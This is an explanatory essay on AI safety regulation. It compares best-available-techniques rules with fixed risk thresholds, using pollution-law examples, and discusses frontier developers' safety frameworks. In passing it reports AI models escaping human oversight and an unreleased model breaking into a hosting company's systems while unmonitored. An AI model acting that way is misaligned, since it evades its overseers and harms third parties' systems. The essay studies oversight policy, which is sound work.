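# Best available techniques or fixed risk thresholds as the basis for AI safety rules

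## Two ways to write a safety rule

A government can write a safety rule for a hazardous industry in two basic ways. It can limit how much risk a company may impose on other people and let the company decide how to stay within the limit. Or it can require every company to do as well as the best methods in use allow, and accept whatever risk remains. Pollution law has used both for more than fifty years. Rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are much newer, but they already contain parts of both. For example, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI combines a ceiling on risk with a duty to keep up with the best methods.

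The matter is unsettled in the United States. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies for assessing and reducing severe risks. In September 2026, senators were debating a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask AI developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That same week, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the Senate to have the government, rather than companies, set binding safety standards. Neither proposal specifies whether a company would have to prove that the risk from its model is below some level or only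 that its precautions are as good as any other company's.

### The companies, the harms and the safeguards

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The definition is relative. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) counts a system as frontier AI if it can perform a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced systems. An earlier wording had "today's most advanced models". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that without "today's", the frontier moves as models improve. A model can therefore stop counting as frontier AI without becoming any less dangerous.

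The rules address severe harms. A model might help terrorists acquire a biological weapon, or help criminals attack power grids and other critical infrastructure. It might also escape human control and do large-scale damage on its own. Koessler and colleagues called this last risk the more speculative concern in 2024, but by September 2026 the coalition that wrote to the Senate was citing recent incidents of models escaping human oversight and committing computer crimes. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, sets numerical thresholds for "catastrophic risk". The law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), gives these as one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that does over $1 billion of damage to property.

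A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. A model that can explain how to culture a pathogen does damage only if someone wants to misuse it, gets access to it, obtains a useful answer and then carries out the plan despite society's defences. A misuse filter blocks the answer. Access controls keep unknown users away from the most dangerous functions. Protecting the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, stops a thief from running a copy without the filter. Some of the nine safety practices that Schuett and colleagues discuss work less directly. For example, testing models for dangerous capabilities and sharing the results can show a developer or a regulator which safeguards a model needs.

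The risk that remains after all of this is called residual risk. A fixed risk threshold caps it, but a rule that requires the best available techniques does not.

### A river and a factory

Suppose a factory discharges a toxic metal into a river, and a regulator has to write a limit into the factory's permit.

A regulator can base a pollution limit on the harm the pollutant does to aquatic life. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes recommended limits of this kind, and its *Water Quality Standards Handbook* (2023) describes how it derives them. Laboratories expose aquatic organisms from eight taxonomic groups to the pollutant. Tests of 48 to 96 hours measure the effects of short exposure, and tests lasting from a week to more than four weeks measure effects on survival, growth and reproduction. The EPA uses the results to estimate its limits, which its *National Recommended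 Water Quality Criteria Tables* define as the highest concentrations that should pose no significant risk to the majority of species. It typically averages the short-term limit over one hour and the long-term limit over four days, and it lets the water exceed either limit no more than once in three years so that the ecosystem can recover. The calculation does not include cost, and the EPA states that its criteria do not reflect whether anyone has the technology to meet them. The counterpart of this harm-based limit in AI is a risk threshold.

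Under a best-available rule, the regulator starts instead from the filters. It surveys factories of the same type, finds the treatment that works best at a cost the industry can bear, measures the pollution that still comes out of the pipe, and makes that level the limit for all of them. The EPA's *Learn about Effluent Guidelines* describes this procedure for industrial wastewater. The agency develops the limit independently of the discharge's effect on the receiving water. Factories can choose their own equipment, as long as they meet the limit.

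Invented figures show how much the two rules can differ. Suppose the fish can tolerate 10 micrograms of the metal per litre, and the best affordable filter reduces the level in the factory's wastewater to 200. If the factory discharges into a large river that dilutes the wastewater a hundredfold, the harm-based limit is 1,000 micrograms per litre of wastewater, so the best-available rule is five times stricter. If it discharges into a small stream that dilutes the wastewater only fivefold, the harm-based limit falls to 50. The filtered wastewater would put 40 micrograms in each litre of the stream, four times what the fish can tolerate. The best-available rule would still allow this discharge, but to meet the harm-based limit the factory would have to develop new technology, move or close.

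So neither design is inherently stricter. American water law uses both. The EPA's *Permit Limits-TBELs and WQBELs* explains that permit writers start with a limit based on the available technique and must add a tighter one where the first does not protect the water. It also explains that when factories, farm run-off and natural sources together pollute a river, the state has to work out the total load the water can take and divide it among them. A limit on society's total risk from AI would likewise have to be divided among several frontier developers.

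Legislators have given "best available techniques" a fairly exact meaning. The European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), which governs industrial emissions, defines each word of the phrase. "Techniques" covers both the technology and how operators design, build, maintain, run and decommission a plant. A technique is "available" if it has been developed to a scale that the industry can adopt under economically and technically viable conditions, taking costs and advantages into account. "Best" means most effective in protecting the environment as a whole. The definition therefore excludes methods that work only in a laboratory and methods that would bankrupt the industry. The European Union (2024) kept the definition when it amended the directive.

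British safety law has a similar rule called ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Cost also matters under ALARP, but the standard is what the company itself could still do, not what its peers do. The company must keep reducing risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

### Four limits that look alike

"Threshold" has at least three meanings in AI policy, and people often mistake a fourth kind of limit for one of them because it is also a number.

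A **risk threshold** is a fixed limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer may impose. Koessler and colleagues give an example from American aviation: the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, they sketch a threshold under which a system may not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a stated amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points, but they leave both numbers blank. California's statute sets figures only for severity, at 50 people and $1 billion. For likelihood, it uses the words "foreseeable and material", which could cover one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. The figures define which disasters the law covers, but they are not a risk threshold because they do not fix how much risk of such a disaster a developer may run.

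A **capability threshold** is a level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers stronger safeguards. Developers use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks as a proxy for risk because it is easier to test what a model can do than to estimate what people will do with it. But risk also depends on who can use the model, how many people want to misuse it, and how well society has prepared. Two models with the same skill in biology pose different risks if one is open to anyone and the other only to vetted laboratories. Koessler and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2023 framework called its thresholds "risk thresholds", although it defined them by what models can do.

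A **computing-power threshold** only determines who is covered. The European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). California also uses a computing threshold, and adds a revenue threshold for "large" frontier developers. Amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly. A developer that crosses one of these thresholds takes on duties but has not broken a rule. Koessler and colleagues consider training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk but a convenient first filter, because companies and regulators can measure it easily and forecast it before a model exists.

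The remaining kind is a **number derived from the best technique**, and it is the easiest to misread. The EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010) gives the standard for American sewage works as no more than 30 milligrams of suspended solids per litre and at least 85 percent removal, on a monthly average. The agency took these figures from performance data on plants that combine physical and biological treatment, but they look just like a river limit set to protect fish. A good way to tell the two apart is to ask what discovery would justify changing the number. A better treatment plant would justify tightening only the sewage standard, while a finding that trout are more sensitive than anyone had thought would justify lowering only the river limit.

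The same ambiguity can arise in AI. Suppose a rule requires misuse filters to block 99 percent of a set of dangerous test requests. If the regulator chose 99 because it judged the harm from the last 1 percent tolerable, the number comes from a risk threshold. If it chose 99 because the best filter on the market blocks 99 percent, the number comes from the best available technique, and nobody has judged whether the remaining harm is tolerable.

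The term "technology-based" has two meanings. The EPA applies it to the sewage standard, which plants may meet by any method. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) uses it only for a standard that requires a specific device. Critics who object that technology-based rules lock in existing equipment may have only the second meaning in mind.

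### Asking for the best, and asking for more than the best

A best-available rule usually requires what someone already achieves. American law on toxic air pollution, for example, aims to bring dirtier plants up to the standard of cleaner ones. The EPA's *Setting Emissions Standards Based on Technology Performance* explains that existing major sources must at least match the level that the top-performing 12 percent of similar sources have reached.

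A technology-forcing rule sets a target that no technique in use meets, so that firms have to develop one. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) calls the US Clean Air Act of 1970 probably the most famous example. The act required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides by 1975. Its chief sponsor in the Senate, Edmund Muskie, accepted that industry might have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". According to the National Research Council, no new car sold in the United States in the 1974 model year had a catalytic converter. A year later about 81 percent had one that dealt with carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, and by 1981 the more advanced three-way catalyst, which also controls nitrogen oxides, had arrived. The government had meanwhile postponed the deadline for the full cut.

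The line between the two kinds of rule is not perfectly sharp. The National Research Council's definition of technology forcing is less ambitious than Muskie's version, because it presupposes that someone has shown the technology to work in an experiment or a pilot. And if a whole industry performs badly, the EPA may set a best-available limit stricter than anything the industry currently achieves by borrowing a technique from a different industry, though that technique already exists and has a known record.

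People often confuse best-available rules with technology forcing, but the arguments for them are different. The case for a best-available rule is that a working plant proves the target is feasible and shows roughly what it costs, and most of the gain comes from laggards catching up. That case is weak where the leader's own performance is poor. Technology forcing is a bet that firms will invent under pressure, and it depends on the regulator judging well how far they can go and holding firm if they miss the deadline. The success of the catalytic converter, which came from technology forcing, is therefore little evidence of what a best-available rule would do for AI safety, and evidence that laggards catch up does not show that anyone will invent a better safeguard.

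A risk threshold can become technology-forcing even if no one intended it. If a government fixed a tolerable risk of an AI-assisted biological attack and no existing safeguard could bring a new model's risk below that level, the developer would have to invent a better safeguard or withhold the model. Under a best-available-techniques rule, the developer could release the model with the best existing safeguards.

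### What the choice depends on

The question for AI is which of these designs, or what mixture of them, would most reduce severe risks in practice. The answer depends largely on what the regulator has to know. A regulator that limits pollution in a river needs toxicology and a map of the water, while one that requires filters needs to inspect factories. Koessler and colleagues judged in 2024 that estimates of AI risk were still highly unreliable. That is a reason not to rely on a risk threshold alone, though it does not show that comparing safeguards is easy.

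Once the factory on the large river meets its limit of 1,000 micrograms, it has no legal reason to filter further, even if a cheap filter would get it to 200. A developer comfortably under a risk threshold might likewise see no reason to reduce risk further. A best-available rule seems to avoid this, provided that the required level rises when methods improve. That depends on who has to revise the level, how often, and who gains from delay.

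A rule requiring the best available techniques also needs a way to decide which techniques are best. An inspector can measure a wastewater plant's outflow in milligrams per litre, but it is much less obvious how to rank two misuse filters, or how to weigh a strong filter against strong protection of model weights. Each type of rule also changes how much a company gains from inventing a better safeguard. A developer whose new method becomes the legal minimum may gain an advantage over its rivals, or may regret disclosing the method.

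## How environmental regulators turn the best technique into a legal limit

Environmental agencies have been ranking rival techniques for decades, using methods set out in their statutes and manuals. An agency can work out what one planned factory could achieve, or it can survey a whole industry and set one limit for every plant in it. The United States does both. The European Union surveys the industry first and then has a local authority choose each plant's limit from a range.

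### Starting from the top

In the United States, regulators individually review large new plants, and large expansions of old ones, in places where the air already meets national standards. Each must use the "best available control technology". The U.S. Code defines this as an emission limit based on the "maximum degree of reduction" that the permitting authority, usually a state agency, finds achievable for that plant after considering energy, environmental and economic effects.

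This definition does not specify how much cost is too much. *A Critical Review of the Environmental Protection Agency's Standards* (Wilson, Martin and Friedland, 1990) describes how the EPA filled in the details through guidance documents and appeals over individual permits. The central document is the EPA's draft workshop manual (1990), which explains a "top-down" method the agency introduced in a December 1987 memorandum. The applicant starts with the most stringent technique and has to accept it unless there is a good reason not to. If the applicant could start from the weakest legal option instead, the agency would have to argue for every improvement.

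The method has five steps. First, the applicant lists every technique that could practically be used on the equipment. The list must include techniques from other countries, techniques that other industries use on similar exhaust gases, cleaner production processes, and combinations of these. In the manual's example, a factory that paints electronic components has four basic options, and combining them produces four more.

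A technique counts as available once it has reached licensing and commercial sales, so the applicant can leave pilot-stage techniques off the list and does not have to wait for research to finish. The EPA has not normally used the review to change what the applicant wants to build. For example, a company planning a coal-fired power station has not had to consider a cleaner gas turbine unless the state asks for that comparison. An AI regulator would similarly have to decide whether releasing a less capable model counts as a safeguard or as a different product.

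In the second step, the applicant removes the techniques that would not work, and has to show why on physical, chemical or engineering grounds. For example, one way of removing nitrogen oxides needs exhaust gas at 1,300 to 2,100 degrees Fahrenheit, so it cannot work on a turbine whose exhaust is at about 1,000. If spending more would solve the problem, the technique stays on the list and the applicant can raise the expense later. These judgments can go out of date quickly. In another of the manual's examples, the applicant rules out a catalyst because sulphur in fuel oil would poison it, but the EPA added in a footnote that better catalysts had since made the technique feasible.

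Third, the applicant ranks the remaining options by how much pollution each would still release. This requires a common unit, such as pounds of dust per ton of cement, and an assumption about how well each device will perform. The same type of scrubber (a device that washes pollutants out of exhaust gas) can remove very different shares of a pollutant depending on its design and operation. The manual's default assumption is that the new plant can match the best result another plant has achieved with the same device, unless the applicant shows a relevant difference.

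The fourth step is to consider cost, energy use and side effects, starting with the top option. An applicant who accepts that option does not normally need to supply cost figures for the others, but one who wants to reject it has to show that something about the plant makes it unusually expensive or harmful, such as a scrubber needing large amounts of water in a desert. The company's own finances mostly don't matter. The agency compares the cost of removing a ton of pollution with what similar plants have paid, and if the figures are of the same order, it initially treats the option as affordable.

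The applicant also cannot reject a technique just because it would make little difference to the surrounding air. The agency checks separately that the plant will not push the area over an air quality standard, but a plant that passes this check must still use the best technique, which a harm-based limit would not require.

Finally, the agency bases the permit on the most effective option that the applicant has not eliminated. If the applicant's case against an option is inadequate, the agency is supposed to set the limit as if the plant would use that option.

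When the EPA began to apply the review to greenhouse gases, it kept the same five steps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's BACT Guidance for Greenhouse Gases from Stationary Sources*. The guidance treated better energy efficiency as the most likely result. A more efficient coal plant still emits most of its carbon dioxide, so even a careful search for the best available technique can end in a weak limit if no strong technique is affordable.

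### The price of the last 80 tonnes

Most of the argument in a review is about the fourth step. For example, suppose a planned factory would emit 1,000 tonnes of a pollutant a year without controls, and two techniques remain after the first three steps.

| Technique | Tonnes removed per year | Cost per year | Average cost per tonne | Cost of each additional tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option B | 900 (90%) | $2.7 million | $3,000 | $3,000 |
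| Option A | 980 (98%) | $9 million | about $9,200 | $78,750 |

The average cost is the total yearly cost divided by the total tonnes removed. The incremental cost is the extra $6.3 million that A costs over B, divided by the 80 extra tonnes it removes.

Suppose similar factories have paid up to $10,000 a tonne. Option A's average cost is within that range, so A is the best available technique and the factory may emit 20 tonnes a year. But A looks far too expensive when judged by its incremental cost. If the agency rejects it for that reason, the factory may emit 100 tonnes a year, even though the engineering facts are the same.

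There is a good economic argument for looking at the incremental figure. If other factories can still remove pollution for $3,000 a tonne, the $6.3 million spent on removing the last 80 tonnes here could remove 2,100 tonnes there. The average obscures this because it combines the last 80 tonnes with 900 that were cheap to remove.

The EPA tells applicants to calculate both figures, but it warns that "undue focus on incremental cost effectiveness" can make a reasonable technique look too expensive. One reason is that the incremental figure depends on which other options are on the list. If the list also included an option C that removed 950 tonnes for $4.5 million, the step from C to A would cost $150,000 a tonne, although nothing about A had changed. The incremental figure is also more sensitive to errors in the cost estimates, which are typically accurate to plus or minus 20 to 30 percent,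 according to the manual. In the original example, if A were 30 percent cheaper than expected, its average cost would fall by 30 percent but its incremental cost would fall by 43 percent, to $45,000 a tonne.

The manual works through a hypothetical example of a gas turbine that runs only 1,000 hours a year, to meet peak electricity demand. Steam injection would remove 240 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at $2,470 a ton. Adding a catalyst would remove another 20 tons at $56,200 a ton, raising the average cost to $6,600 a ton. The catalyst system could also release up to 20 tons of ammonia a year. The applicant rejects the catalyst, and the reviewing agency agrees, partly because even the average cost is far above what similar plants have paid.

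In a second version, the turbines run for 5,000 hours a year and have equipment that cools the exhaust to a suitable temperature for the catalyst. The average cost with the catalyst drops to $2,531 a ton, and according to the manual there is no persuasive economic reason to reject it. So the same device can be the best available technique at one power station and not at another. In a region with an air pollution problem, according to the manual, even a cost of $6,600 a ton might not rule the catalyst out.

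A case-by-case review can therefore adapt to differences between plants, but it gives the applicant many chances to argue, because the applicant supplies the list, the estimates and the explanation of why its plant is unusual. The agency needs enough expertise to notice what is missing.

### A floor that ignores cost

Congress left much less room for argument over toxic air pollutants in 1990, after a harm-based approach had produced few standards in two decades. The EPA now sets one limit for a whole category of plants. It must require the greatest reduction it considers achievable, taking cost into account, but the limit can't be weaker than a legal minimum called the floor. In *Sierra Club v. EPA*, published by Justia, a federal appeals court quoted an earlier ruling that these floors apply "without regard to either costs or the other factors" in the statute.

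For existing plants, the floor is the average emission level of the best-performing 12 percent. If the category has fewer than 30 plants, the U.S. Code (2023) uses the average of the best five instead. For a new plant, the floor is the level that the best-controlled similar source has achieved in practice.

Suppose an industry has 50 plants. The cleanest 12 percent, or six plants, emit 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9 grams of a toxic metal per tonne of product, and the other 44 emit between 10 and 60. The average of the best six is 5 grams, so the limit for existing plants can be no looser than that. This ignores the EPA's allowance for normal variation in a plant's emissions. Only four plants already emit 5 grams or less. The plants at 7 and 9 grams have to improve, even though their emissions were counted in the average. Any new plant has to match the cleanest plant's 2 grams.

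The EPA can then consider whether to set a limit stricter than the floor of 5 grams. If a technique would bring every plant down to 3 grams at a reasonable cost, the agency can set the limit at 3. It cannot set the limit at 8, even if some plants would have to close to reach 5, because it can consider cost only when deciding whether to go beyond the floor.

This arithmetic requires less judgment than the top-down review, but it depends heavily on data because the statute counts only plants for which the EPA has emissions information. If the agency had figures for 25 of the 50 plants, and the plants at 2 and 3 grams were not among them, the floor would be looser. The best-five rule can also weaken the standard in a small category. Five plants out of 20 are a quarter of the industry, and the fifth may not be very good. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a similar rule for AI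 would average in most or all of the industry unless the legislature chose a different number.

Congress also required state and local agencies to work out an equivalent limit for each plant if the EPA misses its deadline for a category by more than 18 months. The EPA wrote a manual explaining how to do this.

### Other meanings of "best"

The same factory can face a tougher rule, the "lowest achievable emission rate", if it is built where the air fails a national standard. The U.S. Code defines this rate as the stricter of two levels: the tightest limit in any state's plan for that type of plant, unless the applicant proves it is unachievable, and the tightest level any such plant has achieved in practice. Cost is not a criterion. If even one comparable factory had ever removed 98 percent of the pollutant, this factory would have to install option A or do equally well by other means, regardless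 of the $78,750.

This strict rule also affects factories in cleaner areas. Their top-down reviews must list any technique that the rule has required a plant to use, and the EPA notes that such a technique is usually the top option. An applicant in a cleaner area can still reject it on grounds of cost, but must explain why.

The EPA also sets national minimum standards for new plants in categories such as power stations, based on the best system that has been "adequately demonstrated". A limit set through a top-down review can never be looser than these standards. According to the Congressional Research Service (2014), courts have held that a standard can rest on adequately demonstrated technology even if no existing plant of that type can meet it.

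The Clean Water Act has several tiers of standards, and which one applies depends on the pollutant and on whether the factory already exists. The EPA's 2010 manual for permit writers, the source of the sewage standard described earlier, explains how the tiers differ.

| Standard | What it covers | Performance it is based on | How cost counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practicable control technology | Existing factories, all pollutants | The average of the best plants in the industry | The EPA weighs total cost against the reduction in pollution |
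| Best conventional pollutant control technology | Existing factories, ordinary pollutants such as suspended solids and grease | Treatment beyond the practicable level | The extra cost must pass a two-part test, which includes a comparison with public sewage works |
| Best available technology economically achievable | Existing factories, toxic and other non-conventional pollutants | The best performance in the industry, even that of a single plant | The industry must be able to bear it, but the EPA need not weigh it against the benefits |
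| New source performance standards | New factories | The best demonstrated technology | The EPA considers cost, but a new factory can build the technology in from the start |

Congress thus used "best" sometimes to mean the average performance of several good plants and sometimes the performance of one outstanding plant. It set stricter requirements for toxic pollutants than for ordinary ones, and for new plants than for old ones. Where the EPA has not issued national limits for an industry, the permit writer must use professional judgment to set limits for each plant.

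An AI law that required "best available" safeguards without defining the term would leave open whether developers have to match the leader or the average of the leading group, and whether a safeguard can be too expensive to require.

### The European system of ranges

The European process begins when the European Commission brings together national governments, the industry concerned, environmental groups and the European Chemicals Agency for a long negotiation over data. They exchange information on how well plants perform, which techniques they use and what those techniques cost. The result is a reference document for the industry. Its most important part, the "conclusions" on best available techniques, becomes legally binding when the Commission adopts it as a decision. One example is the European Commission (2021) decision on large combustion plants, which covers power stations.

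Companies may not want competitors to see their data, and the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024) restricts access to confidential business information. Only the Commission and public officials who have signed a non-disclosure agreement routinely receive it in full. Other participants normally receive a version that does not identify the plant. If anonymous data would make the exchange ineffective, representatives of trade associations and environmental groups can see the original once they have signed a non-disclosure agreement too. A similar arrangement might suit AI developers, who have commercial reasons to keep their safeguards secret and also have to worry that describing them publicly would help attackers.

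The conclusions usually give a range of emission levels for each pollutant, because the same technique performs differently at different plants. The local authority then writes a limit into each plant's permit, which must keep emissions within that range under normal operating conditions. Authorities have four years from publication to update existing permits and make sure the plants comply.

The process is slow. The 2024 directive limits the exchange of information to four years for each document and sets a goal of reviewing every document every eight years. Four years of discussion followed by four years of permit updates would take up that whole period, so some plants could first meet a standard when its replacement is due.

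A range also allows lenient permits. Suppose the conclusions give a range of 20 to 100 milligrams per cubic metre, and a plant could reach 30 with the techniques they describe. Under the 2010 directive, the authority could still write 100 into the permit. The European Union concluded that authorities had made a practice of setting limits at the "laxest end" of the range, and that this had undermined environmental protection and discouraged the leading companies.

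The revised directive requires the authority to set the strictest limit that each plant can achieve. The operator must assess whether its plant can meet the strict end of the range, and gets a looser limit only if it shows that the best available techniques would not get the plant there. In the example, the operator would have to explain why it cannot reach 20, and the permit would set the limit at 30. This brings the European system closer to the American top-down review, where the company also has to justify anything short of the best performance.

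The industry groups EUGINE, EUTurbines and EUROMOT (2024), which represent makers of engines and turbines, stressed that the directive requires the authority to consider the entire range. They are right, and 20 is not the automatic limit. But the directive does not allow the authority to choose 100 for a plant that can reach 30.

An authority can still set a limit above the range if it finds that the plant's location, local environmental conditions or technical characteristics would make the cost of compliance disproportionate to the environmental benefit. It must publish its reasons, and it must reassess the exemption at least every four years. It cannot grant an exemption that would cause significant pollution.

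It is too early to know how much the revision will change permits. Member states had until 1 July 2026 to put it into national law, and for some existing plants the new rule on strict limits may not apply until September 2036. The EU is also revising its industrial emissions law again. ESG Post's *EU Council backs regulatory shake-up to slash environmental red tape* reported that in June 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position for a package meant to cut administrative costs while keeping environmental standards high.

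### Why the permit contains a number

Like the sewage standard, most of these rules leave the choice of equipment to the company. The European Union directive requires authorities to base limits on the best available techniques "without prescribing the use of any technique or specific technology". American law also defines best available control technology as an emission limit, despite its name.

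Companies may have less choice of technique in practice than in law. A company that installs the regulator's reference technique can be fairly confident of meeting the limit, while one that tries something new risks missing it. The EPA manual also tells agencies to state in the permit which technology the limit is based on.

An explicit exception covers pollution that is too difficult or expensive to measure. The American agency can then require a particular design, piece of equipment or working practice, but it should still accept other means that achieve equivalent results. This exception could be more relevant to AI than the main rule. A regulator that could not reliably measure how much misuse a filter prevents might require a certain kind of filter or testing procedure, and would then have little basis for judging whether an alternative was equivalent.

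### Who has the last word

Under all of these systems, someone has to decide whether a company's excuse is good enough. In the American top-down review, the state normally decides. But states also want jobs and investment, and a state with lenient permitting may attract a factory from a stricter one.

The Supreme Court case *Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation v. EPA* (2004) arose after the company that ran the Red Dog zinc mine in northwestern Alaska sought to add a diesel generator. State officials first identified the best available technology as a catalyst system that would remove about 90 percent of the generator's nitrogen oxides. The company preferred a cheaper technique that would remove about 30 percent, and the state eventually accepted it. The state acknowledged that the catalyst was more effective and technically feasible, but cited the mine's competitiveness and its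 importance to the local economy. It had no financial data from the company showing that the catalyst would harm either. The EPA ordered the company to stop building the generator.

The Court sided with the EPA by five votes to four. The Congressional Research Service summarises the holding as allowing the agency to override a state's determination of the best available control technology. But the state still makes the initial decision, and the EPA can step in only if that decision is unreasonable in light of the statute and the evidence. In court, the EPA bears the burden of proof. The ruling also left Alaska free to reconsider the permit and try to justify the cheaper technique with better evidence.

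The four dissenting justices objected that Congress had given the decision to the "permitting authority", here the state, and that the EPA should have challenged the permit in the state's own review process and courts. The majority was more concerned that states would compete for industry by weakening their permits. Without a federal check, a state could have followed every step of the review, agreed that the catalyst was the better technique, and still approved the weaker one on economic grounds it had not verified.

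## How thresholds work in AI safety rules

Under a best-available rule, permit writers begin with what a plant could do to reduce its pollution. Frontier developers instead wrote their safety frameworks by starting with a disaster they want to prevent and working back to the abilities a model would need to contribute to it.

### From a feared disaster to a release decision

A developer derives a capability threshold from a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. One threat in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a person with an undergraduate science degree, or a group of such people, trying to make a chemical or biological weapon of a known kind. A model crosses the threshold for this threat if it could significantly help those people obtain and use a weapon that might do catastrophic damage.

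The developer then has to test whether its model can do this. Nobody can run the real experiment, so developers rely on substitutes, such as quick tests of biological knowledge and slower trials in a laboratory. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to apply the safeguards required at that level. Anthropic's include classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls against theft of the model weights. Finally, someone has to decide whether all this is good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

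A mistake at any step can undo the later ones. If a safeguard depends on an estimate of a model's ability, it will be missing when the estimate is too low. During testing in 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do.

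None of these steps requires anyone to estimate how likely the disaster is. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. They warned that this could make a threshold stricter than the actual risk justifies.

### Where a risk threshold would enter

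A risk threshold could apply to the release decision or earlier, when the developer chooses its capability thresholds. The following example uses invented numbers to show the difference.

Suppose a government decides that a new model may add no more than a 0.1 percent chance per year of a successful biological attack. Suppose also that 200 people a year would try to use the model for this, that its misuse filter fails against one in 20 of them, and that one in 1,000 of those who get past the filter would carry out an attack. Multiplying these figures gives 0.01 expected attacks a year, or about a 1 percent chance, which is ten times the limit. The developer could not release the model until it had a filter that failed against only one person in 200, or had cut the risk tenfold in some other way. This is the direct use of a risk threshold, in which a company estimates the risk, compares it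 with the limit, adds safeguards if necessary and estimates again. Koessler and colleagues found that this is the most common way other industries use risk thresholds.

The indirect use starts from the same limit. Without a filter, 200 people would together reach the limit if each had a 1-in-200,000 chance of success. The capability threshold should be set at the amount of help that would give them this chance, because a model that helped less would not need a filter. The developer would look for a test result that corresponds to that amount of help, and after that its staff would only have to run the test.

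The arithmetic is simple, but most of the inputs are guesses. For example, if only 20 people a year would try, the original filter is good enough. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those when making decisions about a model. They thought a risk estimate could also inform the release decision directly, without determining it. A company whose estimate exceeded the limit might, for instance, have to notify its board or a regulator, which could be able to veto the release.

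Someone also has to choose the limit, and other industries don't agree on one. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two limits of this kind, regulators commonly apply ALARP, which takes the cost of further reductions into account.

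How strict a limit should be also depends on which risks it covers. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three dangers together, which is about the sum of the old limits. A government that set separate limits for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control would similarly have to make each one stricter than a single limit on all three together.

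A limit on added risk needs a baseline. The baseline could be a world without advanced AI, or one in which rival companies have already released similar models. The second makes almost any single release look harmless. Koessler and colleagues warned that if companies could also include the models they expected rivals to release, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. Two years later, the choice of baseline was central to Anthropic's rewrite of its policy.

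### Anthropic's original policy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that the policy was the first framework of its kind and that 11 other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026.

The policy consisted of conditional commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in considerable detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what safeguards much more capable models would need.

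Most importantly, the 2023 text committed Anthropic to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more powerful models outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures. The company also described the policy as a public commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic never put a number on "acceptable", so the policy did not set a full risk threshold, but it had the same practical effect because the company was supposed to wait if no adequate safeguard existed.

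The first version of Anthropic's policy had an escape clause that covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader clause. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another frontier developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

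Anthropic also changed some of its thresholds and safeguards as its models approached them. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, at the level it had first considered, should lead to more evaluation and preparation but not automatically to stricter safeguards. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model made little difference. That may well be right, but a company that can change its own threshold shortly before reaching it is less constrained than a factory with a permit.

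The policy still had some effect. Anthropic says that it developed more accurate classifiers to comply with ASL-3, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. The thresholds worked less well for persuading others that a danger had arrived. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The company applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, but it could not use the results to convince governments or competitors to do the same.

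### The 2026 rewrite

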